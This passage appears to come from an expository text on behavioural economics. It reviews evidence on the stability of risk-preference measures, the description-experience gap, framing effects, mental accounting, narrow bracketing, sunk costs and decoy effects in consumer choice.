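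Economists have mostly preferred tasks, because people can easily say they are daring when nothing is at stake. Banks and other financial firms usually just ask their clients how they feel about risk. Reports of behaviour concern real risks, but they also depend on opportunity. For example, a person without a car can't drive recklessly.

### Do the measures agree?

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures of all three kinds to 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin. The average correlation was 0.20 between two self-ratings, 0.18 between two reports of behaviour, and only 0.08 between two tasks. Tasks were also almost unrelated to self-ratings (0.06) and reports of behaviour (0.03). When the researchers averaged each person's rank across the tasks, the results looked much as if every task had ranked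 people at random.

A companion analysis compared six tasks that the same people had completed for real money. Correlations between people's ranks on any two tasks ranged from 0.06 to 0.34. People's overall level of risk taking also changed from task to task. In the balloon task everyone was risk averse, stopping earlier than they would have if they were maximising expected value. In a card game, where participants turned over cards until they chose to stop or hit a losing one, 79% were risk seeking. Only 13% were risk averse in all six tasks, compared with about 9% expected by chance, and nobody was risk seeking in all six.

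The self-ratings and reports of behaviour had enough in common for Frey and colleagues to extract a general factor, a single score that summarises what different measures share, as researchers do with intelligence tests. The model also contained seven narrower factors, for things like financial and health risks. Together the factors explained 31% of the variation in people's scores. The general factor accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of all the variation. It explained little or nothing about how people behaved in the tasks.

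More than half of the 39 measures were self-ratings, so self-ratings had a large influence on the general factor. A different mix of measures might have produced a different factor, but it would not have made the tasks agree with the self-ratings or with each other.

### Do people's answers last?

Six months later, 109 of the participants repeated all the measures. The general factor was very stable, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two sessions. The correlations averaged 0.68 for single self-ratings, 0.65 for reports of behaviour and 0.46 for tasks.

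Longer studies found a similar gap. In *Risk Preference*, Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018) estimated that measurements taken five years apart had a correlation of about 0.5 for self-ratings and 0.2 for choices between lotteries. Self-ratings were hardly less stable after ten years, and only slightly less stable than major personality traits. These correlations measure whether people keep their rank relative to others, so they would still be perfect if everyone became more cautious with age at the same rate.

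In 2025, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, analysed 358 measures from 33 long-running surveys with 579,114 respondents. They estimated the reliability of each kind of measure, which is the share of the differences between people that is not random error. The table compares their averages with the results from Basel and Berlin:

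| | Self-ratings | Reports of behaviour | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with itself after six months (Frey and colleagues) | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Correlation with others of its kind (Frey and colleagues) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Reliability (Bagaïni and colleagues) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Correlation with others of its kind (Bagaïni and colleagues) | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

Across all pairs of measures, the average correlation was 0.17. Between measures of different kinds, it was about 0.1 or less.

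These averages combine areas of life with very different reliabilities. Reports of smoking had a reliability of 0.91, while reports of unethical behaviour had one of 0.18. The reliability of self-ratings varied much less, from 0.52 for risks at work to 0.66 for recreational risks. Self-ratings were most stable in middle age, as were reports about smoking, alcohol and drugs. The stability of task results showed no clear pattern with age.

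### Why do the measures disagree?

Random error lowers the correlation between two measures even when they measure the same thing. Researchers can correct for this if they know how reliable each measure is:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

We can correct the average correlations from Basel and Berlin for unreliability by treating the correlation between a measure's results six months apart as its reliability. The corrected correlation is 0.08 ÷ √(0.46 × 0.46) = 0.17 for two tasks, and 0.06 ÷ √(0.46 × 0.68) = 0.11 for a task and a self-rating. Frey and colleagues corrected every pair of measures separately. The correlations rose substantially, but the gap between the tasks and the other measures remained.

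The survey averages make error look more important. For two tasks, the corrected correlation is 0.20 ÷ 0.25 = 0.80, although the uncertainty in both figures allows anything from about 0.5 to 1. Perhaps the tasks in those surveys were more alike, since nearly all concerned money and many surveys had room for only a few. Even so, the correction raises an observed correlation of 0.1 between a task and a self-rating to only about 0.26. So error may explain much of the disagreement between similar tasks, but it can't explain why tasks and self-ratings disagree. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed.

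Simple counts of risky choices could miss a stable taste, because someone with a fixed λ might gamble freely in a task without losses and cautiously in one with them. The companion analysis therefore estimated λ by fitting cumulative prospect theory to three of the tasks. The median λ was 1.36 and 1.64 in two sets of lotteries but 0.43 in the card game, which would mean that people gave losses less than half the weight of gains. A person's λ in one task also barely predicted their λ in another. The analysis then compared cumulative prospect theory with expected utility theory and a model of random choice, and the same model fit best in all three tasks for only 17% of people. People therefore seem to change how they decide from one task to the next. Differences in numerical ability did not explain the inconsistency.

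People may also have separate attitudes to different kinds of risk; a mountaineer, for example, can be careful with her savings. In the surveys, measures agreed more closely when they concerned the same area of life, and this mattered more than whether they were the same kind of measure. In *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026) asked 760 people how often they took various everyday risks. People's general willingness to take risks predicted their behaviour on its own, but not once the researchers accounted for impulsivity, sensation seeking and other traits. Attitudes to health and social risks still helped to predict it.

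That result also raises a doubt about the general factor. Frey and colleagues' self-ratings included scales of impulsivity and sensation seeking, so the factor may partly reflect those traits rather than a separate taste for risk. But Asp and colleagues surveyed people only once, so they could not tell whether impulsivity leads people to take risks directly or by first making them like risk.

Separate attitudes to risk in different areas of life can't explain why people's results differed across the six tasks, since all six involved money and none involved health, work or sport. Frey and colleagues suggest that people construct a preference in response to each task's format and instructions. Their own results support this better than the survey averages do. If every task measured one fixed attitude plus random error, results from two equally reliable tasks should correlate as strongly as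 results from the same task taken twice. But the correlation was 0.08 between different tasks and 0.46 between repeats of the same task. Something lasting influenced people's choices in each task, but most of it did not carry over to other tasks. It could be a habit, a skill or a preference that they constructed in the same way both times.

Self-ratings may agree with each other better than tasks do because people answer them by recalling similar episodes from their own lives. In an earlier meta-analysis of impulsivity, self-ratings correlated at about 0.5 with reports by people who knew the participants, compared with 0.1 for tasks. A flattering self-image could also make self-ratings agree with each other, but it would not explain why they agree with other people's reports.

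### Choosing from description and from experience

Tasks also differ in how people learn the odds. A lottery list gives the odds, while players of the balloon task learn them by bursting balloons. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) showed that this difference can reverse what most people choose.

They divided 100 students into two groups. One group read descriptions of the options. The other saw two unmarked buttons on a screen and learned about each option by clicking on its button, which drew an outcome at random. These students could click as often as they liked without winning or losing anything. Then they chose one option to play for real money. Each problem had 25 participants in each group:

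| Option with higher expected value | Alternative | Chose first option from description | Chose first option from experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
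| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and the difference was statistically significant in every problem except the second. In the first problem, the rare outcome is winning nothing, which has a 20% chance. Most people who read the description avoided the gamble, while most who clicked took it. In the fifth problem, the rare outcome is the 32-point prize, and clicking made people less willing to gamble. People who read the descriptions chose as if they gave rare outcomes extra weight, which fits prospect theory, while people who clicked chose as if they gave rare outcomes too little. Researchers call this difference the description-experience gap.

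### Did people underweight rare events or just not see them?

The students didn't click very often. In the fifth problem, the typical student drew seven times from the gamble. Someone who does that has a 0.9^7 = 48% chance of never seeing the 32-point prize, and 18 of the 25 students never saw it. They were choosing between a button that had always given them nothing and one that had always given them 3 points.

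More generally, people who draw small samples are more likely to see a rare outcome too seldom than too often. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from an option with a 10% chance of a prize, they will average two prizes each. About 392 people will see fewer than two, including 122 who see none, and about 323 will see more than two. In the experiment, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability implied. When the rare outcome was good, 23% of these students chose the option that contained it, compared with 58% of those who saw it at least as often as expected.

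Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that these samples explained almost the whole effect. When they applied prospect theory to the frequencies each student had actually seen, it fitted most of the choices. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the odds. The estimates closely matched what the students had seen. Prospect theory correctly predicted 63% of the choices from these estimates, but only 40% from the true odds.

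If they are right, much of the gap is not evidence about preferences. A man who has never seen the prize and a woman who has read about it have different information, so they could choose differently even if their attitudes to risk were identical. However, guessing would correctly predict half of the choices in such problems, so 63% is modest support for prospect theory.

Later evidence suggests that small samples are the largest cause of the gap but not the only one. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found a robust gap whose size depended on the kind of problem. The gap persisted even with almost no sampling error. When people chose between a safe option and a risky one, they also seemed to weight probabilities differently after sampling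 the options than after reading about them.

Recent draws sometimes had more influence than earlier ones, but only when people decided for themselves when to stop. Wulff and colleagues think this may be because of when people choose to stop. If someone stops clicking once a button has just paid well, her last few draws will match her choice even if she gives every draw equal weight.

The gap between choices based on description and choices based on experience can be much smaller than it was in 2004. *Description-Experience Gap in Choices Between a Described and an Experienced Option* extended the comparison to people who read about one option and sampled the other. In a supplementary experiment with a different mix of problems, people who read about both options made 48% of their choices in a way consistent with giving rare events extra weight, compared with 43% when people sampled both.

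People can choose differently between described and experienced gambles even when no outcome is rare. In *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, Ludvig and Spetch (2011) used gambles with two equally likely outcomes. People who learned from experience took more risks with gains than with losses, the opposite of the usual pattern with described gambles. Small samples can't easily explain this, because they are as likely to contain too many good outcomes as too few.

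In other experiments, every choice counts, so people learn the odds while they are winning or losing. When people repeatedly choose between losing 1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, they prefer the certain loss at first but switch to the gamble within five rounds of seeing the results.

Feedback can change people's choices before they have learned anything from it, so their choices don't necessarily show that they have learned that the large loss is rare. In seven experiments, participants knew the exact odds and made some choices with feedback and others without. They took more risks with feedback, whether or not the gamble had the higher expected value. When they knew from the instructions that feedback would follow, the difference generally appeared on the first choice. Curiosity might explain this when people saw only the result of the option they chose, since they had to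 choose the gamble to see its result. But people also took more risks when they saw both results whatever they chose, and the effect was then larger when the gamble was likely to pay off. The researchers suggested that those people wanted to avoid the regret of seeing that they would have won.

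## Does it matter how a choice is described or divided up?

Unlike sampling a gamble, rewording the options adds no information, so according to the principle of description invariance, it shouldn't change what people choose. When it does, psychologists call the change a framing effect. People's choices also depend on how they divide things up, for example when they consider two decisions separately even though both affect how much money they have.

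### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease likely to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One group read about lives saved, and another read about deaths:

| Group | Sure programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| 152 people | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | 1/3 chance that 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will be (28%) |
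| 155 people | 400 people will die (22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 will (78%) |

The sure programme leaves 200 people alive under either wording, and the risky one has the same odds under both. Someone who cares only about how many people live should therefore choose the same programme both times, but the majority choice changed with the wording.

Prospect theory explains the switch by assuming that the wording sets the reference point. With the 1992 value function, saving 200 people is worth 200^0.88 = 106, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 93, so people should prefer the sure programme. When the outcomes are described as deaths, the sure programme is worth −195λ and the risky one −186λ, where λ is the loss-aversion coefficient, so people should prefer the risky programme. Because λ multiplies both values, the explanation depends on a curved value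 function but not on loss aversion. Adding the 1992 probability weights barely changes the first comparison and increases the risky programme's advantage in the second.

### How large are framing effects?

Researchers usually distinguish three kinds of framing:

- **Risky-choice framing** describes the outcomes of a safe and a risky option as gains or as losses, as in the disease problem.
- **Attribute framing** describes one feature of a thing, such as beef that is 80% lean or 20% fat.
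- **Goal framing** describes either the benefits of doing something or the costs of not doing it. A leaflet might say what people gain from cancer screening or what they risk by skipping it.

Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, collected these estimates:

| Kind of framing | Evidence | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Risky-choice | Meta-analysis corrected for publication bias (2018) | 0.52 |
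| Risky-choice | Many Labs replication (2014) | 0.60 |
| Risky-choice | Survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries (2022) | 0.61 |
| Attribute | Meta-analysis of 25 studies of food (2021) | 0.47 |
| Goal | Meta-analyses of persuasive messages (2008 and 2009) | about 0.10 |

The Many Labs result deserves the most trust because the project reported every sample, which left no room for publication bias. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* reports that 36 groups of participants took the same tests. The effect is still much smaller than in 1981, when Tversky and Kahneman's two groups differed by 50 percentage points in how often they chose the sure programme. Across more than 40 later studies of similar problems, 63% of people chose the sure gain and 41% the sure loss, a difference of 22 points.

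The evidence on attribute framing is thinner. In the food studies, the positive label had a large effect on people's attitudes (0.82) but almost none on their intentions (0.05). The effect also shrinks or disappears when people can try the product. Prospect theory's account of risky choices can't explain this kind of framing, because choosing a packet of beef involves no gamble. A common explanation is that "lean" brings pleasant associations to mind and "fat" unpleasant ones.

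Goal framing may not work at all, since most estimates of its effect aren't statistically significant. In 24 randomised trials of messages about cancer, warnings about losses made people somewhat more likely to get tested in the short run, but neither these warnings nor messages about gains changed attitudes or intentions.

### Does "200" mean "at least 200"?

David Mandel argued that the two versions of the disease problem may not be equivalent for the people who read them. The phrase "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400. If a reader takes it to mean that at least 200 will be saved, she might expect 300 survivors, which is more than the risky programme's average of 200. If she takes "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, she might expect 500 deaths, which is more than the risky programme's average of 400. She would then be right to choose the sure programme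 when the outcomes are described as lives saved and the risky one when they are described as deaths.

Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% of his participants chose the sure programme when it was described by the lives it would save, and 26% did when it was described by the deaths it would allow. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap shrank by about half, but with about 38 people in each group, the reduction wasn't statistically significant. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the test with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly" in the wording. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used "exactly" for years in a classroom version. In two recent years, 63% of his students chose the sure programme when it was described as saving 200 people, and 25% did when it was described as letting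 400 die.

In another experiment, Mandel asked people how they had understood the number. Most said "at least", and only they showed the usual framing effect. That fits his account, but he asked them after they had chosen, so some may have picked the reading that justified their choice.

Another way to remove the ambiguity is to say what happens to everyone. Several small experiments that did so found no framing effect. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, ran a much larger test with 1,697 US adults. Each person made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The table gives the wordings as they would appear in the original disease problem:

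| Wording of the options | Took the risk, gain version | Took the risk, loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.8% | 47.5% |
| Both options described in full | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| "200 saved" or 2/3 chance none saved; "400 die" or 1/3 chance none die | 11.3% | 82.3% |
| "400 not saved" or 1/3 chance 600 saved; "200 do not die" or 2/3 chance 600 die | 62.0% | 20.7% |

Describing the options in full cut the gap from about 24 points to 10. Choosing which facts to mention could also widen it to 71 points or reverse it. Mandel's account predicts most of this pattern, because reading a number as "at least" that many makes an option sound better when the description mentions only its good side and worse when it mentions only its bad side. A simpler theory, that people prefer whichever option the wording presents more favourably, predicts most of it too. Neither theory explains the 10-point gap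 that remains when the description accounts for everyone.

DeKay suggests that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved", and that "200 people will not die" sounds less good than "nobody will die". A model with this adjustment fitted both the remaining effect and the data from an earlier experiment, though he hadn't registered the model in advance. The 10-point gap is the better measure of how far people violate description invariance, because some of the larger gap may come from reasonable guesses about what the wording left out. Listeners may also learn something from a speaker's choice of words, which could explain part of the remaining gap.

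### Splitting a gamble into stages

Tversky and Kahneman also changed people's choices by dividing one gamble into two steps. Players had a 75% chance of leaving with nothing after the first step. If they reached the second, they would receive either $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45, but they had to choose before the game began. 74% chose the $30. Another group was offered the same overall odds in a single step, a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, and only 42% chose the $30.

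Tversky and Kahneman called this the pseudocertainty effect. The $30 seems certain because people ignore the first stage, though they will probably never reach the second. They also describe an unpublished study of a vaccine that halved the risk of disease. People found the vaccine more attractive if it gave full protection against one of two equally common strains than if it worked in half of all cases.

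### Lost tickets and cheap calculators

Mental accounting is the habit of mentally sorting money into separate accounts and judging each on its own. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to imagine arriving at a theatre to buy a $10 ticket and discovering that they had lost a $10 note, and 88% said they would still buy a ticket. Another group imagined that they had already bought a ticket and lost it, and only 46% said they would buy another. Both groups were $10 poorer and could see the play for $10 more. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people charge the second ticket to the same account as the first, so the play seems to cost $20, while the lost note belongs to no particular account.

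In another problem, people were about to buy a jacket and a calculator when they learned that another branch, 20 minutes away, sold the calculator for $5 less. When the calculator cost $15 and the jacket $125, 68% would make the trip, but only 29% would when the prices were swapped, although the trip saved $5 on a total of $140 either way. A curved value function predicts a difference in this direction, but only a modest one. With the 1992 exponent, cutting a price from $15 to $10 is worth only 1.3 times as much as cutting it from $125 to $120.

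Li and Feldman, in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, repeated these problems and 15 others with about 500 Americans each. They found support for 11 of the 17, mixed results for three and no support for the other three. The ticket problem replicated, though the gap was much smaller:

| Problem | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a ticket after losing $10 | 88% | 90% |
| Buy another after losing the ticket | 46% | 77% |
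| Drive to save $5 on a $15 calculator | 68% | 11% |
| Drive to save $5 on a $125 calculator | 29% | 7% |

The calculator result is weak evidence against the effect, because by then hardly anyone would drive 20 minutes to save $5, whatever the calculator cost. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated the problem with different goods and updated prices, and the effect appeared. *The Robustness of Mental Accounting Across 21 Countries* (Priolo, Stablum and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of mental accounting effects on 5,589 people. Every effect held up when the countries were pooled, and effects held up in 133 of 147 separate tests. Some effects may be weaker in poorer countries.

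Separate mental accounts can help people control their spending. A man who knows he overspends on evenings out may set a fixed budget for them, and the budget works only if he counts the cost of a lost ticket against it.

### Two good choices that add up to a bad one

People also tend to consider decisions one at a time when the outcomes will add together, which economists call narrow bracketing. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to look at both of these decisions before answering:

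| Decision | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| First | A: gain $240 for certain (84%) | B: 25% chance of gaining $1,000 (16%) |
| Second | C: lose $750 for certain (13%) | D: 75% chance of losing $1,000 (87%) |

Prospect theory predicts both majority choices, caution with gains and risk taking with losses. Altogether, 73% of people chose A and D, and 3% chose B and C. Adding up the amounts shows what each pair offers:

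- **A and D:** a 25% chance of $240 + $0 = $240, and a 75% chance of $240 − $1,000 = −$760.
- **B and C:** a 25% chance of $1,000 − $750 = $250, and a 75% chance of $0 − $750 = −$750.

The odds are identical, but B and C leave the person $10 better off whether they win or lose. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the two totals to another 86 people, all of them chose B and C. In a version played for real money, with the amounts divided by 50, 60% of participants still chose the inferior pair and 6% chose B and C.

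Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker showed in 2009 that this mistake isn't peculiar to prospect theory. Suppose a woman's attitude to a gamble never depends on how much money she has. Her utility for a sum x can then take the form −e^(−ax), where a is a positive number that measures her risk aversion. For two independent gambles X and Y, her expected utility is:

−E[e^(−a(X + Y))] = −E[e^(−aX)] × E[e^(−aY)]

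She can minimize each factor separately, so she loses nothing by bracketing narrowly. Rabin and Weizsäcker proved that anyone who brackets narrowly and whose attitudes to risk differ from hers will choose an inferior combination in some pair of decisions. In their laboratory experiment with real stakes, 28% of participants chose an inferior combination in a problem like the one above. They estimated that 89% of people bracket narrowly, but the estimate assumes a particular form for people's preferences.

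Andrew Ellis and David Freeman (2024) designed a test that doesn't require this assumption. A narrow bracketer should make the same choice from a set of options whatever else she is deciding, while a broad bracketer should choose the same total whenever the same totals are available. In experiments on investing, sharing money and shopping, 40–43% of participants made choices consistent with narrow bracketing and 0–16% made choices consistent with broad bracketing. After allowing for how easily random choices could fit each description, they classified 74% of participants as narrow bracketers, 13% as broad and 6% as in between.

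Offering people the combined gamble can change their minds. Li and Feldman asked 506 people about a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100, and 25% accepted. When the offer was 100 such tosses, 49% accepted. It's surprising that about half still refused, because they would lose money overall only if they won 33 tosses or fewer, which has a probability below one in 2,000.

### Do taxi drivers stop when they reach a target?

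Taxi drivers can choose how long to work, and their hourly earnings vary from day to day. A driver who brackets narrowly might aim for a fixed income each day, say $240. He would then work 12 hours on a day that pays $20 an hour and 8 hours on a day that pays $30, earning $480 in 20 hours. If he swapped the hours, he would earn $520.

Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Richard Thaler reported in 1997 that New York drivers worked shorter days when their hourly earnings were higher. But hourly earnings are the day's takings divided by the hours worked, so mistakes in recording hours also affect the earnings figure. If a driver takes $240 in 10 hours but his record shows 8, the data show a short day with high pay, and enough such errors would make drivers appear to have earnings targets. Camerer and his co-authors tried to correct for this by using what other drivers earned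 on the same day, and they still found shorter days when earnings were higher.

Henry Farber repeated the analysis in 2015 with records of every New York taxi trip from 2009 to 2013. Drivers generally worked longer when earnings were higher, even when they could not have anticipated the increase. Few cut their hours sharply when earnings rose, which is what drivers working toward an income target would do. New drivers who responded less to higher earnings were more likely to quit, and those who stayed responded more strongly as they gained experience.

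Farber's data are far more extensive, and they make it implausible that most drivers have a fixed daily target, though targets could still have a weaker influence. Neil Thakral and Linh Tô found in 2021 that New York drivers were more likely to stop after earning more than usual, and that recent earnings had a larger effect than money earned earlier in the shift. They proposed that drivers' targets adjust during the day. A driver who did well in the morning would be used to it by the evening, so an analysis of whole days could easily miss the effect.

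### Sunk costs

A sunk cost is one that a person can't recover. The sunk cost effect is the tendency to let such costs influence a decision, as when someone sits through a dull film because the ticket was expensive. Tversky and Kahneman explained it as another result of mental accounting. Leaving early means closing the mental account for the ticket at a loss, while staying seems to give the money some use.

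Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested the sunk-cost effect at a university theatre in 1985. The first 60 people who asked for a $15 season ticket were randomly assigned to pay full price, $2 less or $7 less. In the first half of the season, those who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discounted groups. Because the prices were assigned at random, the difference can't be due to keener theatregoers paying more. The difference disappeared in the second half of the season, perhaps because people had stopped thinking about the payment.

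Later experiments have mostly used imaginary situations. The first Many Labs project asked people whether they would go to a football match in freezing weather. They were more inclined to go if they had paid for the ticket than if it had been free, with an effect size of about 0.3. When Li and Feldman asked 502 people about going to a game, 32% said they would go with tickets that had cost them $40, compared with 14% with tickets from friends. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Stefan Roth, Thomas Robbert and Lennart Straus found support for the sunk cost effect in decisions to use something already paid for and to continue a project. The effect may also depend on the type of cost. Petrov, Chan and colleagues recount in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (2023) that Dilip Soman found a weaker effect for time than for money in 2001.

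Other predictions about past gains and losses have done worse in replication. Tversky and Kahneman argued that a gambler who is $140 down at the end of a day will take a $10 bet at 15 to 1, because it could bring him back to even. In the original research on this idea, 60% of people who imagined having just lost $30 chose a one-third chance of winning it back over a sure $10, compared with 24% in Li and Feldman's replication. People in the original research also became more willing to gamble after a win. After gaining $30, 70% accepted an even chance of winning or losing $9, compared with 28% in the replication.

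Some decisions that look like the sunk cost effect are sensible. Suppose a company plans to spend $1 million on a bridge, has spent $600,000, and then learns that the bridge will be worth only $800,000. It should finish the bridge, because the remaining $400,000 will buy something worth twice that, even though the project wasn't worth its full cost. A past cost can also be useful evidence, since a person who once paid a high price may have had good reasons that she no longer remembers. And a builder who abandons projects whenever they become unprofitable may be unable to get new contracts. None of these reasons applies to a theatregoer who got a random discount, but outside an experiment they are hard to tell apart from a reluctance to waste money.

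## Do the other options on offer change what people prefer?

In framing experiments, people see the same options described in different words. Other experimenters keep the descriptions the same and add another option. If context independence holds, the addition shouldn't change how anyone ranks the original options.

### Adding a third speaker

Suppose that 100 shoppers choose between two portable speakers. Speaker A costs $60 and runs for 10 hours, while speaker B costs $120 and runs for 20. Half the shoppers choose each. The table gives invented results for similar groups of 100 who also see a third speaker:

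| Third speaker | Effect | Choose A | Choose B | Choose third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 50 | 50 | |
| $130, 18 hours | Attraction | 40 | 58 | 2 |
| $180, 30 hours | Compromise | 30 | 48 | 22 |
| $115, 19 hours | Similarity | 48 | 27 | 25 |

The $130 speaker is worse than B on both price and battery life, but it runs longer than A. Researchers call an option like this a decoy, and the rise in B's share when it appears is the attraction effect. When the $180 speaker is added, B becomes the middle option and does better against A, which is the compromise effect. The $115 speaker is very similar to B and about as good, so it takes most of its buyers from B. This is the similarity effect.

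Regularity is the rule that adding an option cannot raise another option's share. It must hold if everyone has a fixed ranking, because a person who picks B out of three speakers would also have picked it over A alone. Random utility models imply it too, because in them the options on offer don't affect a person's ranking when she chooses. In the table, only the attraction effect breaks this rule. B's share rises from 50 to 58, so at least eight people must rank A and B differently when the decoy is there.

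The compromise effect breaks context independence less obviously. B, the $120 speaker, loses two buyers, while A, the $60 one, loses 20. If rankings were fixed, 20 of the 22 people who bought the $180 speaker would otherwise have bought the $60 one, which is possible but odd, because the $120 one is closer to what they wanted.

The similarity effect doesn't require anyone to change their ranking, even though A now outsells B. The new speaker's buyers could be 23 people who would otherwise have bought B and two who would have bought A. The effect is evidence only against models such as the logit, in which a new option takes the same proportion of buyers from each of the others.

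### The early evidence

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto demonstrated the attraction effect in 1982. They asked students to choose among products such as cars, restaurants and beers, and found that adding a decoy tended to increase the share of students who chose the option that was clearly better than the decoy. Hardly anyone chose the decoy. The result contradicted the usual assumption that a new product takes sales mainly from the products it resembles.

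In 1989, Itamar Simonson proposed that people who are unsure what they want choose the option they can best justify. A shopper can justify buying speaker B by saying that it beats the decoy on everything, or that it avoids both extremes. Simonson used this idea to predict the compromise effect and then found it. The decoy and compromise effects both tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choices to others.

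Simonson and Amos Tversky reported a well-known example in 1992. When people chose between cameras costing $170 and $240, half picked each. After the experimenters added a $470 camera, 57% picked the $240 camera, 22% the $170 one and 21% the $470 one. The rise from 50% to 57% is small enough to be chance, so it doesn't show that regularity failed. The fall in the $170 camera's share is better evidence that the added camera changed preferences, because few people who wanted a $470 camera would have had the $170 one as their second choice.

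### Numbers and pictures

By 2014, the attraction effect was among the most studied findings in marketing. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, pointed out that nearly all the evidence came from products described entirely by numbers, such as a television with a quality rating of 7.3 and a price of $390. Shoppers normally look at the screen instead. In some of their 38 studies, they showed one attribute as a number to some people and as a picture to others. For example, one group read that a gamble had a 28% chance of winning, and another saw a wheel with 28% of its area shaded. The table gives the share who chose the option that the decoy should have helped, without and then with the decoy:

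| Study | Number | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles (507 people) | 14%, then 28% | 24%, then 26% |
| Other gambles (791 people) | 21%, then 37% | 34%, then 35% |
| Televisions (240 people) | 33%, then 57% | 53%, then 35% |

The decoy helped only when people saw numbers. The television result is less certain than the others because, in a repeat with 4,033 web users, about 15% of those who saw the decoy chose it, many of them probably by clicking at random. An attraction effect appeared only after the researchers adjusted for random answers, and then only with numbers, not with pictures.

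The pictures also changed people's choices when there was no decoy. In the second gamble study, 21% took the riskier gamble when they read the odds and 34% when they saw the wheel. People in a related study judged the wheels accurately, with average estimates within two percentage points of the true odds, so the change in choices looks like a failure of description invariance.

Frederick and colleagues suggest that numbers make certain comparisons possible. Consider three cars:

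- 25 miles per gallon for $25,000
- 35 miles per gallon for $35,000
- 36 miles per gallon for $42,000

Each extra mile per gallon costs $1,000 when moving from the first car to the second and $7,000 when moving from the second to the third, so the second car looks like good value. People can't do this calculation with a photograph of a hotel room, because it gives them no number for the room's quality.

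Frederick and colleagues ran another 19 studies with things that people could taste, see or recognise, such as jelly beans, hotel rooms and films. None produced an attraction effect. In one, adding a watered-down grape drink to a choice between grape and cherry cut the share of normal grape from 53% to 39%, though this fell just short of statistical significance. They call such a drop a repulsion effect. Across the 19 studies, the share of the product that resembled the decoy fell by about 6 percentage points on average, and about 6% of people chose the decoy. The competing product's share therefore hardly changed, as if the people who chose the decoy would otherwise have chosen the product it resembled.

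This also suggests that some people didn't consider the decoys inferior. One decoy was jalapeño popcorn, which is worse than butter popcorn only to someone who likes it less. Huber, Payne and Puto replied in the same year that the effect is robust when researchers reproduce the original conditions. For example, people need to notice that the decoy is inferior, and a strong existing preference between the other two options can prevent the effect. They added that their experiment tested an assumption in choice theory. Louise Lee (2014) reported for Stanford's business school that Simonson also thought the effect still applied, with some caveats.

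The reply defends the effect better as evidence about preferences than as a sales technique, since shops rarely meet these conditions. In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, Yang and Lynn (2014) tested 23 kinds of product and produced the effect reliably in only 11 of 91 attempts. If decoys never worked, chance would produce about two significant results in the expected direction, so the effect probably exists. But the studies were large enough that it should have appeared more often. Pictures or meaningful verbal descriptions made it substantially smaller.

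Later research has complicated the contrast between numbers and pictures. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2022) distinguishes between visible attributes that are quantities and those that are qualities. A picture can show that one pizza is larger than another as clearly as a number can, but a difference in flavour isn't an amount. In 2021, Anna Trendl, Neil Stewart and Timothy Mullett found no attraction effect in choices between films, which differ mainly in quality and style.

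A decoy can also have the opposite effect, even when people are judging simple quantities. Mikhail Spektor, David Kellen and Jared Hotaling reported in 2018 that people judging the sizes of rectangles were sometimes less likely to pick the one that resembled a smaller decoy. Andrea Cataldo and Andrew Cohen found in 2019 that the layout of the information could strengthen, weaken or reverse the attraction, compromise and similarity effects. A shopper's preference may therefore depend on whether a website lists products in rows or columns, as well as on which products it lists.

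It is also unusual for one person to show all three effects. Nicolas Berkowitsch, Benjamin Scheibehenne and Jörg Rieskamp found in 2014 that people with a strong attraction effect tended to have a strong compromise effect and a weak similarity effect. If a third of a group shows each effect and nobody shows two, the group's average will show all three. This matters for models that aim to explain how one person could show them all.

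### Six jams or twenty-four

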